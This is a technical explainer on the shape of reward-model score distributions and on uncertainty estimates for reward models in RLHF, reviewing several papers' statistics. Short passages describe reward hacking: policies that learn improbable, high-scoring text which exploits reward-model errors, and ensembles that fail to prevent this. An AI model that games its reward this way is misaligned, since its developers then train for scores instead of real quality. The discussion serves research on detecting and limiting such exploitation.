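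The first tool is a Q-Q plot, also called a normal probability plot. It plots the i-th smallest of the n scores against the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability (i − 0.5)/n. Gaussian scores lie close to a straight line. Adding a constant to the scores or rescaling them changes only the line's position and slope, so the undetermined offset doesn't affect the check. A long left tail makes the left end drop below the line, and a ceiling on the scores flattens the right end.

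The ends of the line vary from sample to sample even when the data are Gaussian. The highest of 1,000 Gaussian scores is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but it varies by about a third of a standard deviation. Plotting twenty simulated Gaussian samples of the same size next to the real one shows roughly how much variation to expect. A hundred responses are enough to reveal strong skew this way.

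Skewness and excess kurtosis put numbers on the departures. For n Gaussian scores, their standard errors are roughly √(6/n) and √(24/n).

| Responses to the prompt | Standard error of skewness | Standard error of excess kurtosis | Expected responses in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 100 |

A test with a threshold of two standard errors detects a true departure of three standard errors about 85% of the time. Detecting a skewness of 0.5 at that rate takes about 220 responses, and detecting an excess kurtosis of 0.5 takes about 860. A common best-of-n budget of 32 responses is too small for either, so failing to reject the Gaussian at that size is very weak evidence that the scores are Gaussian.

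The size of a departure from a Gaussian matters more than its statistical significance, since with enough responses every prompt will fail a significance test. If the scores follow a left-skewed gamma distribution with a skewness of −0.5, the top 1% starts 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on how the scores are used. With 50 prompts, two or three will exceed two standard errors on each measure by chance.

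Skewness and kurtosis can miss separate peaks. A smoothed histogram shows them, but the number of peaks depends on the amount of smoothing, so it's worth trying several widths. Hartigan's dip test avoids this choice by measuring the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest one with a single peak. The main difficulty is that a sample may miss small groups. If 2% of responses are refusals, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, while a sample of 1,000 should contain about 20. Using the labels recorded at the start to plot refusals separately from answers, or correct answers separately from incorrect ones, is often more useful than a general test because it reveals groups that overlap too much to form visible peaks.

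The last check is on the right tail and requires the most data. It measures how far the scores above a high threshold exceed it on average, and how this average excess changes as the threshold rises. The average excess stays constant for an exponential tail, grows for a power-law tail, and shrinks for a Gaussian, from 0.47 standard deviations at the start of the top 10% to 0.34 at the start of the top 1%. With 1,000 responses, the top 1% contains ten scores, so their average excess is uncertain by about 30%. That is as large as the drop expected for a Gaussian, so 1,000 responses are too few to show whether the average excess shrinks. With 10,000 responses, the top 1% contains about 100 scores and the uncertainty falls to about 10%.

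Many papers use the Hill estimator for the tail, but adding a constant to every score changes its result, which is a particular problem for Bradley-Terry scores. The estimator averages the logarithm of the ratio between each of the highest scores and the threshold. For a tail that falls like x^(−α), it estimates 1/α, and for lighter tails it should drift towards zero as the threshold rises. For a standard Gaussian with the threshold at the top 1%, it gives about 0.13. Subtracting 1 from every score raises this to 0.21, and adding 10 lowers it to 0.03, although the shape is the same in all three cases. Average excesses over the threshold stay the same because the constant cancels.

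### What measurements have found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of reward scores because heavy-tailed errors in a reward model can defeat a KL penalty. They sampled 16,000 short sequences from Llama 7B-chat at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The histogram was skewed left, but the normal probability plot was approximately straight. The Hill estimator did not stabilize, and a plot against exponential quantiles bent downwards, as it does for tails lighter than exponential.

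Kwa and colleagues also used Starling to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. The scores had a slight right skew and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The Hill estimator was around 0.20 at high scores, which, taken at face value, implies a power law with exponent 5. They call the overall evidence ambiguous, which is reasonable because a Gaussian with certain offsets can produce a similar Hill value. A smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave approximately normal scores on random tokens, so the shape depends on both the reward model and the text.

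The Llama result is the more relevant of the two, because nobody deploys a policy that writes random tokens. However, each sequence began with five random tokens, so the 16,000 responses opened in many different ways, and the result is closer to a pooled histogram than to one prompt's score distribution. It makes very heavy tails less likely for that reward model, but it doesn't show that a Gaussian would fit any particular prompt.

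Sampling also misses high-scoring responses that are extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search and found a sequence that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama would write that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340). Text this improbable will not appear in a histogram, however many responses one samples, but a policy trained against the reward model may learn to produce some of it.

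*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) is a more recent paper on adaptive best-of-n, which varies the number of samples by prompt. It plots score histograms for individual prompts from three datasets, using pairings of four language models with three reward models. It describes the distributions as mostly smooth, with a few modes and sometimes skewed. They are closer to Gaussian than the refusal example above, but for some prompts the distribution has more than one mode and so isn't Gaussian.

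Their method estimates each prompt's score distribution, typically from 90 responses, to decide where further samples would help most. They tried a Gaussian fit, a skew-normal fit (a Gaussian with an extra parameter for asymmetry), and kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every observed score and averages the bumps. The kernel method did better than both fitted curves for most model pairs and datasets. This is meaningful because the kernel method would be at a disadvantage if the scores were Gaussian. With 90 scores, the standard rule for bump width inflates the variance by about 17% and shrinks any skewness by about a fifth. The evidence is still indirect because the comparison measured how well the method allocated its samples, and several kinds of misfit could explain the difference.

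In Raman and colleagues' results, the clearest departure from a Gaussian shape occurred when the reward model ArmoRM scored responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vast majority of those distributions were left-skewed. For this pairing, adaptive allocation beat an equal split of the budget in 78% of batches, compared with 98% and 100% when the other two reward models scored responses from the same language model. They attribute the lower rate to the skew.

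Wan and colleagues examined scores from a Nemotron reward model. They show one prompt with approximately normal scores, which they call the common case, and another where most scores are high and a few are far lower. They say the second pattern occurs occasionally, but they give no count or formal test. To limit the effect of low outliers on the estimate, their method replaces any score below the 1st percentile of its current predicted distribution with the current mean. This protects the estimate less at the start, when protection matters most. After three responses, the predicted distribution is a Student t with two degrees of freedom, so a score must be about seven scale units below the mean to be replaced. After 32 responses, the cutoff is about 2.5 scale units below the mean.

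Another plot shows the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately, pooled over all prompts. Each group is roughly bell-shaped, and the correct answers have a higher mean. The plot doesn't establish that each prompt has two Gaussian groups. Easy prompts contribute more correct answers and hard prompts more incorrect ones, so part of the difference in means may come from the prompts' offsets.

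These measurements suggest that many score distributions are roughly Gaussian in the middle. The evidence is weaker for the tails, where scores from three different reward models show left skew. Much of the per-prompt evidence is visual, and a table of skewness and kurtosis by prompt, with standard errors, would be more useful than another set of selected histograms.

### When the shape matters for collecting comparisons

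Assumptions about the score distribution also matter before training, when developers choose which responses to compare. In arguing for cross-prompt comparisons, Sun and colleagues make an assumption about the distribution of the true utilities of sampled responses, which the scores are meant to estimate.

In the logistic case of the paper's annotator model, the chance of a correct label is σ(β × utility gap), where β is the annotator's ability. If the utilities for one prompt are Gaussian with standard deviation s, as in the paper's example, the average accuracy depends only on β²s². Responses that vary more in utility therefore raise accuracy in the same way as a better annotator does.

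The paper's printed accuracy figures are too low for the density it derives. The difference between two independent utilities, each with variance s², has variance 2s². The density correctly includes the factor of 2, but the printed figures match a variance of s².

| β²s² | Printed accuracy | Accuracy recomputed from the density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.828 |
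| 10 | 0.843 | 0.883 |

The qualitative point still holds, since accuracy still rises with β²s². The Gaussian assumption matters less here than the missing factor. If utilities took two equally likely values with the same variance, the accuracy at β²s² = 1 would be 0.690, 3.5 points below the Gaussian figure, while the missing factor causes a 5-point error. Skew has little effect on accuracy because it cancels in the difference between two utilities, as it does for Gumbel noise.

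Sun and colleagues then prove that labels for cross-prompt comparisons are, on average, at least as accurate as labels for comparisons within a prompt. The theorem requires utilities to follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, not necessarily a Gaussian, that has the same shape for every prompt apart from its centre and width. It also requires labelling accuracy to rise with the utility gap at a diminishing rate, as σ(β × gap) does.

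The conditions on the utilities are unnecessary. Suppose a rod of length t extends to the right along the number line from each of two utilities. The rods overlap by t minus the gap between the utilities, or not at all if the gap exceeds t. Let p₁(z) be the chance that a rod from prompt 1 covers the point z, and p₂(z) the same for prompt 2. The expected overlap is ∫p₁p₂ for a cross-prompt pair, and ∫p₁² or ∫p₂² for a pair from a single prompt. Since 2p₁p₂ is never larger than p₁² + p₂², cross-prompt rods overlap less on average, so the gap, capped at t, is larger on average. Any accuracy curve that the theorem allows is a constant plus a weighted sum of gaps capped at different values of t. The result therefore holds for utilities that are skewed or have several peaks, including the shapes that Raman and colleagues found in scores.

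However, more accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful. Part of the extra accuracy comes from differences between prompts, and a label that mainly reflects which prompt is easier to answer well does little to train the reward model to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues' error analysis also supports comparing responses of similar quality, because an error in the predicted probability p produces an error in the margin about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large, and this factor is 11 times greater at a margin of 4 than at 1.

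## Estimating how uncertain a score is from limited data

A Gaussian describes epistemic uncertainty well when the reward model is a linear head on fixed features and the data contain many comparisons per feature. This holds even if the noise in judgements and the histogram of sampled scores are not Gaussian. The approximation can be badly wrong when there are few comparisons or when the model can fit the preferences perfectly. It is also less justified when the network learns its features from the same data.

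The distribution in question is the range of scores that one response could plausibly deserve, given the preference data collected so far.

### The Laplace approximation

The standard way to obtain this Gaussian is the Laplace approximation, which *RewardUQ* sets out for a linear head. The score is θᵀz, where z is the response's list of features and θ the list of weights. The method starts from a Gaussian prior, which treats each weight, before any data, as an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Each comparison then multiplies the plausibility of a set of weights by the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the judge made. The result, rescaled to a total of 1, is the posterior distribution. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

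J(θ) = Σ −log σ(θᵀd) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. This is the usual training loss, summed over comparisons, plus a penalty on large weights. J has a single lowest point, at the most probable weights.

The slope of J is zero there, so nearby J is roughly a constant plus a quadratic, whose coefficients come from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives:

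H = Σ p(1−p) d dᵀ + λI

Here p is the fitted probability of the judge's choice. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the weights are approximately Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. A score is a linear combination of the weights, so it is approximately Gaussian too, with variance zᵀH⁻¹z. The margin between responses A and B has variance (z_A − z_B)ᵀH⁻¹(z_A − z_B).

Suppose a model has two features, one for citing a source and one for including a table. In 100 comparisons, the responses differ only in the citation, and judges prefer the one with a source 73 times. In another four, the responses differ only in the table, and judges prefer the one with a table twice. With λ = 1, the most probable weight for citing a source solves 73 − 100σ(θ) = θ, which gives 0.95. This is slightly below the observed log odds of 0.99 because of the prior. The most probable weight for including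 a table is 0. H is diagonal, with entries of 21.1 for citing a source and 2 for including a table.

| Quantity | Features (source, table) | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A, with a source and a table | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Score of B, with a table only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Margin of A over B | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.22 |

Both scores are uncertain because the data contain little information about tables. Both responses include a table, though, so this uncertainty cancels in the margin. Adding the two variances as if the scores were independent would give the margin a standard deviation of 1.02, nearly five times too large. Comparing responses therefore requires the whole matrix H⁻¹, not just one error bar per response.

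The Gaussian applies to the margin, not the preference probability. The 95% interval for the margin runs from 0.52 to 1.37, which corresponds to probabilities of 63% to 80%. The probability interval is slightly asymmetric around the estimate of 72%.

The factor p(1−p) measures how much a comparison adds to H. It is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so lopsided comparisons add little. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) use this factor to choose which texts a language-model judge should compare next. Under their Laplace approximation, the best next pair is the one with the largest product of p(1−p) and the current variance of the score difference.

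### Why the judges' noise can have any shape

The posterior is approximately Gaussian because J adds up many comparisons. As their number n grows, J becomes more sharply curved, and the plausible weights occupy a region whose width shrinks like 1/√n. A quadratic fits J better over a narrower region. In the example, the posterior for the citing weight has a skewness of about 0.09, which would fall to about 0.01 with 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions.

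None of this depends on the distribution of latent utility, because a judgement has only two outcomes and the noise matters only through their probabilities. If the noise were Gaussian and the model used the normal CDF, the numbers in H would change but J would still approach a quadratic. The survey by Liu and colleagues states that, without a prior, the estimated weights are approximately Gaussian around the true ones over repeated datasets, with a variance that shrinks like 1/n.

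This argument is stronger than the central limit argument for score histograms because it relies on a sum over comparisons, which can be close to independent if they come from different prompts and people. The histogram argument relies on a sum over thousands of correlated features of a single text.

### Where the approximation breaks down

With 4,096 features and 1,000 comparisons, the feature differences span at most 1,000 directions. In the remaining 3,096 or more, only λ contributes to H, so the posterior equals the prior. The uncertainty there is Gaussian because the developer assumed a Gaussian prior, and λ sets its width.

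The Laplace approximation fails in a different way when the model can fit every choice. Suppose the data contain only five comparisons about citing, judges prefer the response that cites a source every time, and the prior is weak (λ = 0.01, a standard deviation of 10). The Laplace approximation gives a weight of 4.7 with a standard deviation of 4.2, which implies a 13% chance that citing a source makes a response worse. The exact posterior, which is easy to compute numerically for a single weight, gives a chance of 0.1%. It is strongly skewed, with a mean of about 9, because five unanimous votes are compatible with any large weight and only the prior limits the right tail.

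This happens easily when there are many features. By a classical counting argument, a linear model with 4,096 features in general position can usually fit 8,000 comparisons perfectly, even if the labels are assigned by coin flip.

If human choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the posterior may still be very close to Gaussian but centred on the wrong value. In Munos and colleagues' example with cyclic preferences, as data accumulate, the Laplace standard deviation would shrink towards zero around a margin that favours B over A, even though most annotators prefer A.

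The width can be wrong as well. Including every judgement four times roughly halves the standard deviation but adds no information. Treating the correlated pairs from one ranking as independent is a milder version of the same mistake. Statisticians correct the width, but not the centre, with a "sandwich" covariance, H⁻¹GH⁻¹. To compute G, they add up the loss gradients within each prompt or annotator and then sum the outer products of these totals.

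The formula for a linear head treats the features as known. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extends the Laplace approximation to a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that developers train in place of the network's full weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the formulas. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the fitted weights. The variance then has the same form as before, with the gradient of the output with respect to the adapter weights in place of z and an approximate curvature matrix in place of the exact Hessian.

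This approximation includes some of the uncertainty about features, but its output is Gaussian by construction, so it cannot reveal a skewed or two-peaked posterior. In their survey's discussion of how to select comparisons, Liu and colleagues note that the quality of such local approximations has not been fully studied for deep reward models.

### Ensembles

An ensemble avoids the Hessian by using the standard deviation of its members' scores as the uncertainty. The meaning of this spread depends on how the members differ. If they differ only in their random seed and each is a linear head trained with the penalised loss above, they all converge to the same weights, and the spread is zero even with only five comparisons to train on. A useful spread requires another source of variation, such as resampled training data, a penalty for moving away from each member's own random starting point,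 or a network that can converge to different solutions.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, because all the members made similar errors. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, and adding members of the same kind doesn't help.

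Small ensembles also contain too few scores to show the shape of a distribution. The table is based on the generous assumption that the members' scores are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The middle column also requires this distribution to be Gaussian.

| Members | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one (95% interval) | Highest excess kurtosis the scores can show |
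|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 15 |

The last column follows from arithmetic. The excess kurtosis of five numbers can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when four are equal and the fifth is an outlier at any distance, so five members can't reproduce the logistic distribution's value of 1.2 or that of a heavier-tailed distribution. Also, the chance that none of the five falls in the most extreme 5% of the distribution is 77%. An interval of two standard deviations around a five-member average therefore assumes the distribution's shape and uses a poor estimate of its width.

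The arbitrary offsets in Bradley-Terry scores can also inflate estimates of uncertainty. Suppose five ensemble members give response B scores of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and give response A scores that are higher by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The standard deviations of the raw scores are 3.3 for A and 3.2 for B, which suggests that the ensemble cannot reliably rank the two. But the standard deviation of the margin is only 0.16, because nearly all the spread in the raw scores comes from offsets that the training loss does not determine.

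The simplest remedy is to compute the margin within each member and then take the spread of those margins across members, since each member's offset cancels. For an error bar on a single score, the developer can first subtract each member's average over a fixed set of responses to the prompt. *RewardUQ* instead adds a training penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which centres each pair's scores around zero. It describes this centring as crucial and often overlooked, although its own hyperparameter search selected no penalty for three of the ten base models in the head ensemble.

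Laplace error bars on single scores have the same weakness. Features that depend only on the prompt are identical for both responses, so they cancel in every difference d, and pairwise data cannot reduce the prior uncertainty about their weights.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tests four methods under one evaluation procedure.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Language model |
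|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | Spread of 20 small neural networks on the same features | Frozen |
| LoRA ensemble | Spread of 8 adapters, each with its own linear head | Trained through the adapters |
| Dropout | Spread over 20 random masks, each of which switches off some final features | Trained |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace formula | Frozen |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score of a response is a multiple of log(policy probability / reference probability), plus an offset that depends only on the prompt.

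The researchers started from two families of models. Qwen3 models are general-purpose language models, and the researchers used sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, are versions of Qwen3 that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The comparison includes the LoRA and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because they need more compute. The researchers trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork set (77,000), and the Tulu 3 set (273,000). They chose settings on UltraFeedback's validation pairs and tested the models on RewardBench.

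Each method produces an interval, the score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty estimate. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and CF the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. The ranking score is

CT / (W + α(1−W)) − CF / ((1−W) + αW)

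with α = 0.2. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with CT at 50% and CF at 5%, scores 0.46. If the same model were confident about every pair, it would score 0.40. At this accuracy, making one more prediction confident raises the score whenever that prediction has more than a 70% chance of being right. The ranking score therefore favours narrower intervals than someone who wants 95% certainty would accept.

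*RewardUQ* also measures calibration in two ways. The first, expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted probability and observed preference rate, with predictions grouped by probability. The second is computed the same way for the upper and lower bounds on the probability, but counts only cases where the observed rate falls outside a bound. Infinitely wide intervals would have no such cases, so a low value doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

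The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from Skywork, but fell behind the two that train it when they started from plain Qwen3. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration error was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, but the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

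The gain from Skywork makes sense, because a linear head can only be as good as its features. But the head's Hessian covers only the pairs used to fit the head, so it leaves out any uncertainty remaining in the features learned from the earlier 26 million pairs.

The Bayesian head in this comparison also differs slightly from the Laplace approximation because *RewardUQ*, following earlier work, drops the factor p(1−p) from the Hessian H. This allows H to be updated one comparison at a time without a full recalculation. The factor never exceeds 0.25, so without it each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should, and the standard deviation is at most about half of what it should be wherever the data dominate the prior. In the two-feature example, dropping the factor reduces the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.10. The Bayesian head's intervals also extend only half a standard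 deviation each way, compared with two for the head ensemble and dropout.

The printed equations also imply different priors for the fitted weights and for H, because the equation for the weights averages the loss over comparisons and the equation for H sums it. With λ = 0.01 and 62,000 comparisons, the averaged loss is equivalent to a summed loss with λ = 620. The good ranking scores are therefore stronger evidence that this estimate can flag doubtful pairs than that it is a posterior standard deviation.

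*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found similar inconsistency in a test on three preference datasets. Dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals were generally better than random selection at identifying reliable predictions, but their performance varied by dataset and metric, and the paper's own method ranked first. Conformal intervals take their width from errors on held-out data and don't require a Gaussian distribution. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to measure the estimates separately from the effects of policy training, so its ranking may not carry over to a policy that learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Neither comparison tests whether the uncertainty is Gaussian.

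### Confidence intervals when annotators differ in reliability

The Hessian above treats all annotators as equally reliable. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relax this by multiplying the margin by a reliability s that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

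P(A over B) = σ(s × margin)

The factor s plays the same role as the annotator's ability β in Sun and colleagues' model. A negative s means the annotator tends to pick the worse response. All annotators still share one set of scores. The estimated scores are asymptotically Gaussian even though the noise in latent utility is Gumbel.

The theorem assumes that the score is linear in a fixed number of known, bounded features, that reliability is linear in known characteristics, and that the comparisons are independent and varied enough to determine every weight. Because the fitting algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and the reliability weights, the theorem also requires that the algorithm start close enough to the true weights and run long enough, and that the two sets of weights interact only weakly.

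Under these conditions, the error in a score, multiplied by √n, approaches a Gaussian with variance zᵀK⁻¹z. The matrix K is the average curvature of the loss with respect to the reward weights, minus a term for the information lost by estimating annotator reliability. The 95% interval is the score ± 1.96√(zᵀK⁻¹z/n). If every annotator had a known reliability of 1, the subtracted term would be zero, and with enough data the interval would match the Laplace interval.

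Liu, Lu and Sun tested the intervals in simulations with three reward weights and two reliability weights. For scores at four test points, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons, about 92% with 400, and 95% with 600. The intervals were therefore slightly too narrow with 200 and 400 comparisons, even though that is 40 and 80 comparisons per weight.

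The application to real data has far fewer comparisons per weight than the simulations cover. The researchers built 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and trained on 80% of the pairs. The features are 2,048 numbers from the language model OPT-1.3B, which leaves about 16 comparisons per weight. The pairs also aren't independent, since each person contributed an average of about 28. This matters especially for the reliability weights, because characteristics such as age vary only between people. The interval for the effect of being 35 to 44 years old runs from 0.183 to 0.192, which is probably far too narrow.

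Intervals for single scores also depend on the assumption that the score is linear in the features. Pairwise data usually don't determine each prompt's offset. Once the data determine every weight, the linear formula sets the offset from the features, even though annotators' comparisons never measured it.

The uncertainty in a score comes from the estimated weights, which both scores share, so the variance for comparing two answers should be calculated from the difference between their feature lists. Liu, Lu and Sun instead add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers come from different language models and are therefore independent. In the table example, this made the standard deviation nearly five times too large. If the errors in the two scores are negatively correlated, it makes the interval too narrow. They also give an upper bound for dependent answers, the square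 of the sum of the two standard deviations, which holds whether the errors are positively or negatively correlated but gives an even wider interval.

In one of the paper's examples, two film reviews score 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. In another, two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe score 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval runs from 0.384 to 2.708. Both intervals extend about 1.16 either side of the estimate. Including the covariance could make them much narrower, and some comparisons that the method counts as ties could then become wins or losses.

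## Training a reward model to output a mean and a variance

A developer can give the reward model a second output and train it to produce a variance along with each score, instead of computing an error bar after training. The model then outputs a Gaussian for every response, but only because the developer chose that shape. Pairwise choices contain little information about the width of these Gaussians and even less about whether a Gaussian is the right shape.

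The Gaussian here describes how the value of one response varies from one judgement to the next. It models the noise in latent utility, including the spread across annotators when different people make the judgements.

### A separate variance for each response

Thurstone's simplest model gives every response the same amount of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* starts from a more general version, in which the latent utility of a response is Gaussian with mean r and standard deviation s, and the network computes both from the same features. The preference probability is then

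P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Suppose two responses have mean rewards of 2 and 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, judges prefer the first response 92% of the time. If both are 2, they prefer it 64% of the time. A plain Bradley-Terry model can express a 64% preference only by shrinking the difference in reward to 0.57, so it cannot distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that judges perceive inconsistently. A learned variance is appealing because it might separate these two cases.

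### Averaging the logistic function over a Gaussian margin

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, take a different route to a similar model. Their model, PURM, keeps the logistic function of Bradley-Terry but replaces each score with a Gaussian that has its own mean and standard deviation. To get a preference probability, one draws a value for each response, applies the logistic function to the difference, and averages over all possible draws. Only the difference matters, so the average needs just one random variable:

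P(A over B) = average of σ(z), where z is Gaussian with mean r(A) − r(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)²

This average has no simple exact formula, so PURM samples values of z during training and averages σ(z) over them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the averaged probability for the response the judge picked.

The table shows how the spread of the margin changes the loss on a single judgement. A positive mean margin means the model gave a higher mean reward to the response the judge picked.

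| Mean margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.19 |

The logistic curve flattens as the margin rises above zero. At a mean margin of 1, a draw above the mean gains less probability than an equally distant draw below the mean loses, so more variance lowers the average probability. At a mean margin of −1, the curve bends the other way and more variance raises the average. Training therefore reduces the variance when the model's ranking matches the judge's and increases it when the rankings differ. Sun, Cheng and colleagues say this matches human intuition about confidence.

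Once the model predicts the right preference rate, the judgements that push the variance up and those that push it down cancel out. If judges prefer A 73% of the time, a reward margin of 1 with no spread fits, and the 73% of judgements that push the variance down exactly offset the 27% that push it up. A mean margin of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1 also gives 73%, so the pushes cancel there too. No number of judgements of a single pair can distinguish these two fits.

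The behaviour in the table also depends on averaging over many samples before taking the logarithm. With only one sample per judgement, the expected loss at a mean margin of −1 rises from 1.31 to 1.41 when the standard deviation goes from 0 to 1, because −log σ(z) curves upwards everywhere. Training would then push all the variances towards zero. Anyone who implements the method should check that a larger number of samples doesn't change the fitted variances, or use the approximation

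P(A over B) ≈ Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(2.90 + s(A)² + s(B)²))

where 2.90 is 1.702², from the usual rescaling of the normal curve.

PURM's variance does not measure epistemic uncertainty directly, because the formula draws new values for every comparison, whereas an error in a response's score would carry over to every comparison involving that response. The variance also doesn't shrink as judgements accumulate, and no term in the loss makes it larger on text unlike the training data.

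### PURM's accuracy and its overlap measure

Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained PURM and several alternatives from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench.

| Method | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 82.9% | 0.492 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 0.468 |
| Average of five Bradley-Terry models | 84.8% | 0.466 |

PURM gets most of the ensemble's improvement with about a fifth of the compute. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1.3-point gain over the plain model would remain with a different random seed. They do show that adding a variance output didn't lower the scores.

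To measure uncertainty, PURM does not use the standard deviation s directly. The researchers argue that a wide distribution can still be easy to tell apart from the others if its mean is far from theirs. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. For two Gaussians it is

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(r₁ − r₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

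The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many other responses, including responses to other prompts.

Overlap can't show which of two responses is better, because the formula contains only the square of the difference in means, which is the same whichever mean is higher. It also doesn't show how clear the preference is. For example, two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3 have an overlap of 0.77, and each is equally likely to produce the higher value. Two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and means 1.43 apart have the same overlap, but the one with the higher mean produces the higher value 84% of the time.

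Averaging over other prompts brings back the problem of arbitrary offsets. Suppose every response has a standard deviation of 1 and the mean scores of the other responses follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with a mean score of 0 has an average overlap of 0.89. If its prompt's offset rises by 5, the average overlap falls to 0.07, although no preference probability has changed.

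### Testing the uncertainty estimates

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested the overlap measure on both kinds of uncertainty. To test aleatoric uncertainty, they reversed a share of the training labels. PURM's average overlap rose as the share approached one half, then fell once most labels expressed the reversed preference. The ensemble's standard deviation and BRME, a reward model with several output heads, did not follow this pattern.

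The pattern is correct, but a model can produce it without learning a variance. Reversing labels also shrinks the margins of a plain Bradley-Terry model. A true margin of 2 becomes 0.31 when 40% of the labels are reversed, 0 at 50%, and −0.31 at 60%. As the mean scores move closer together, the score distributions overlap more, even if every response keeps the same standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1, reducing the spread of the mean scores from 4 to 1 raises the average overlap from 0.33 to 0.82.

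To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers compared RewardBench's chat questions with five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM had lower overlap on the chat questions and higher overlap on the unfamiliar data, while the other two methods gave similar values everywhere. This is useful if it holds more widely, but the same alternative explanation applies. A reward model that barely distinguishes between Japanese answers gives them similar scores, so their distributions overlap. Computing the overlap with one fixed standard deviation for all responses would show how much the learned variance contributes. Computing the ensemble's overlap in the same way would also be fairer, since the raw standard deviation used in the comparison includes differences in offsets between members.

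The strongest evidence for PURM comes from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5-3B policy on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and subtracted 10 times the overlap from each mean score. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Training steps to the best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, average score | 896 | 47.0% |
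| Ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The policy started at 14.6%. Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as the plain model, so the gain came from the penalty, not from better mean scores. Subtracting a multiple of s worked less well than subtracting the overlap. However, the comparison may favour the overlap, because the two quantities have different scales and the researchers describe trying several weights only for the overlap penalty.

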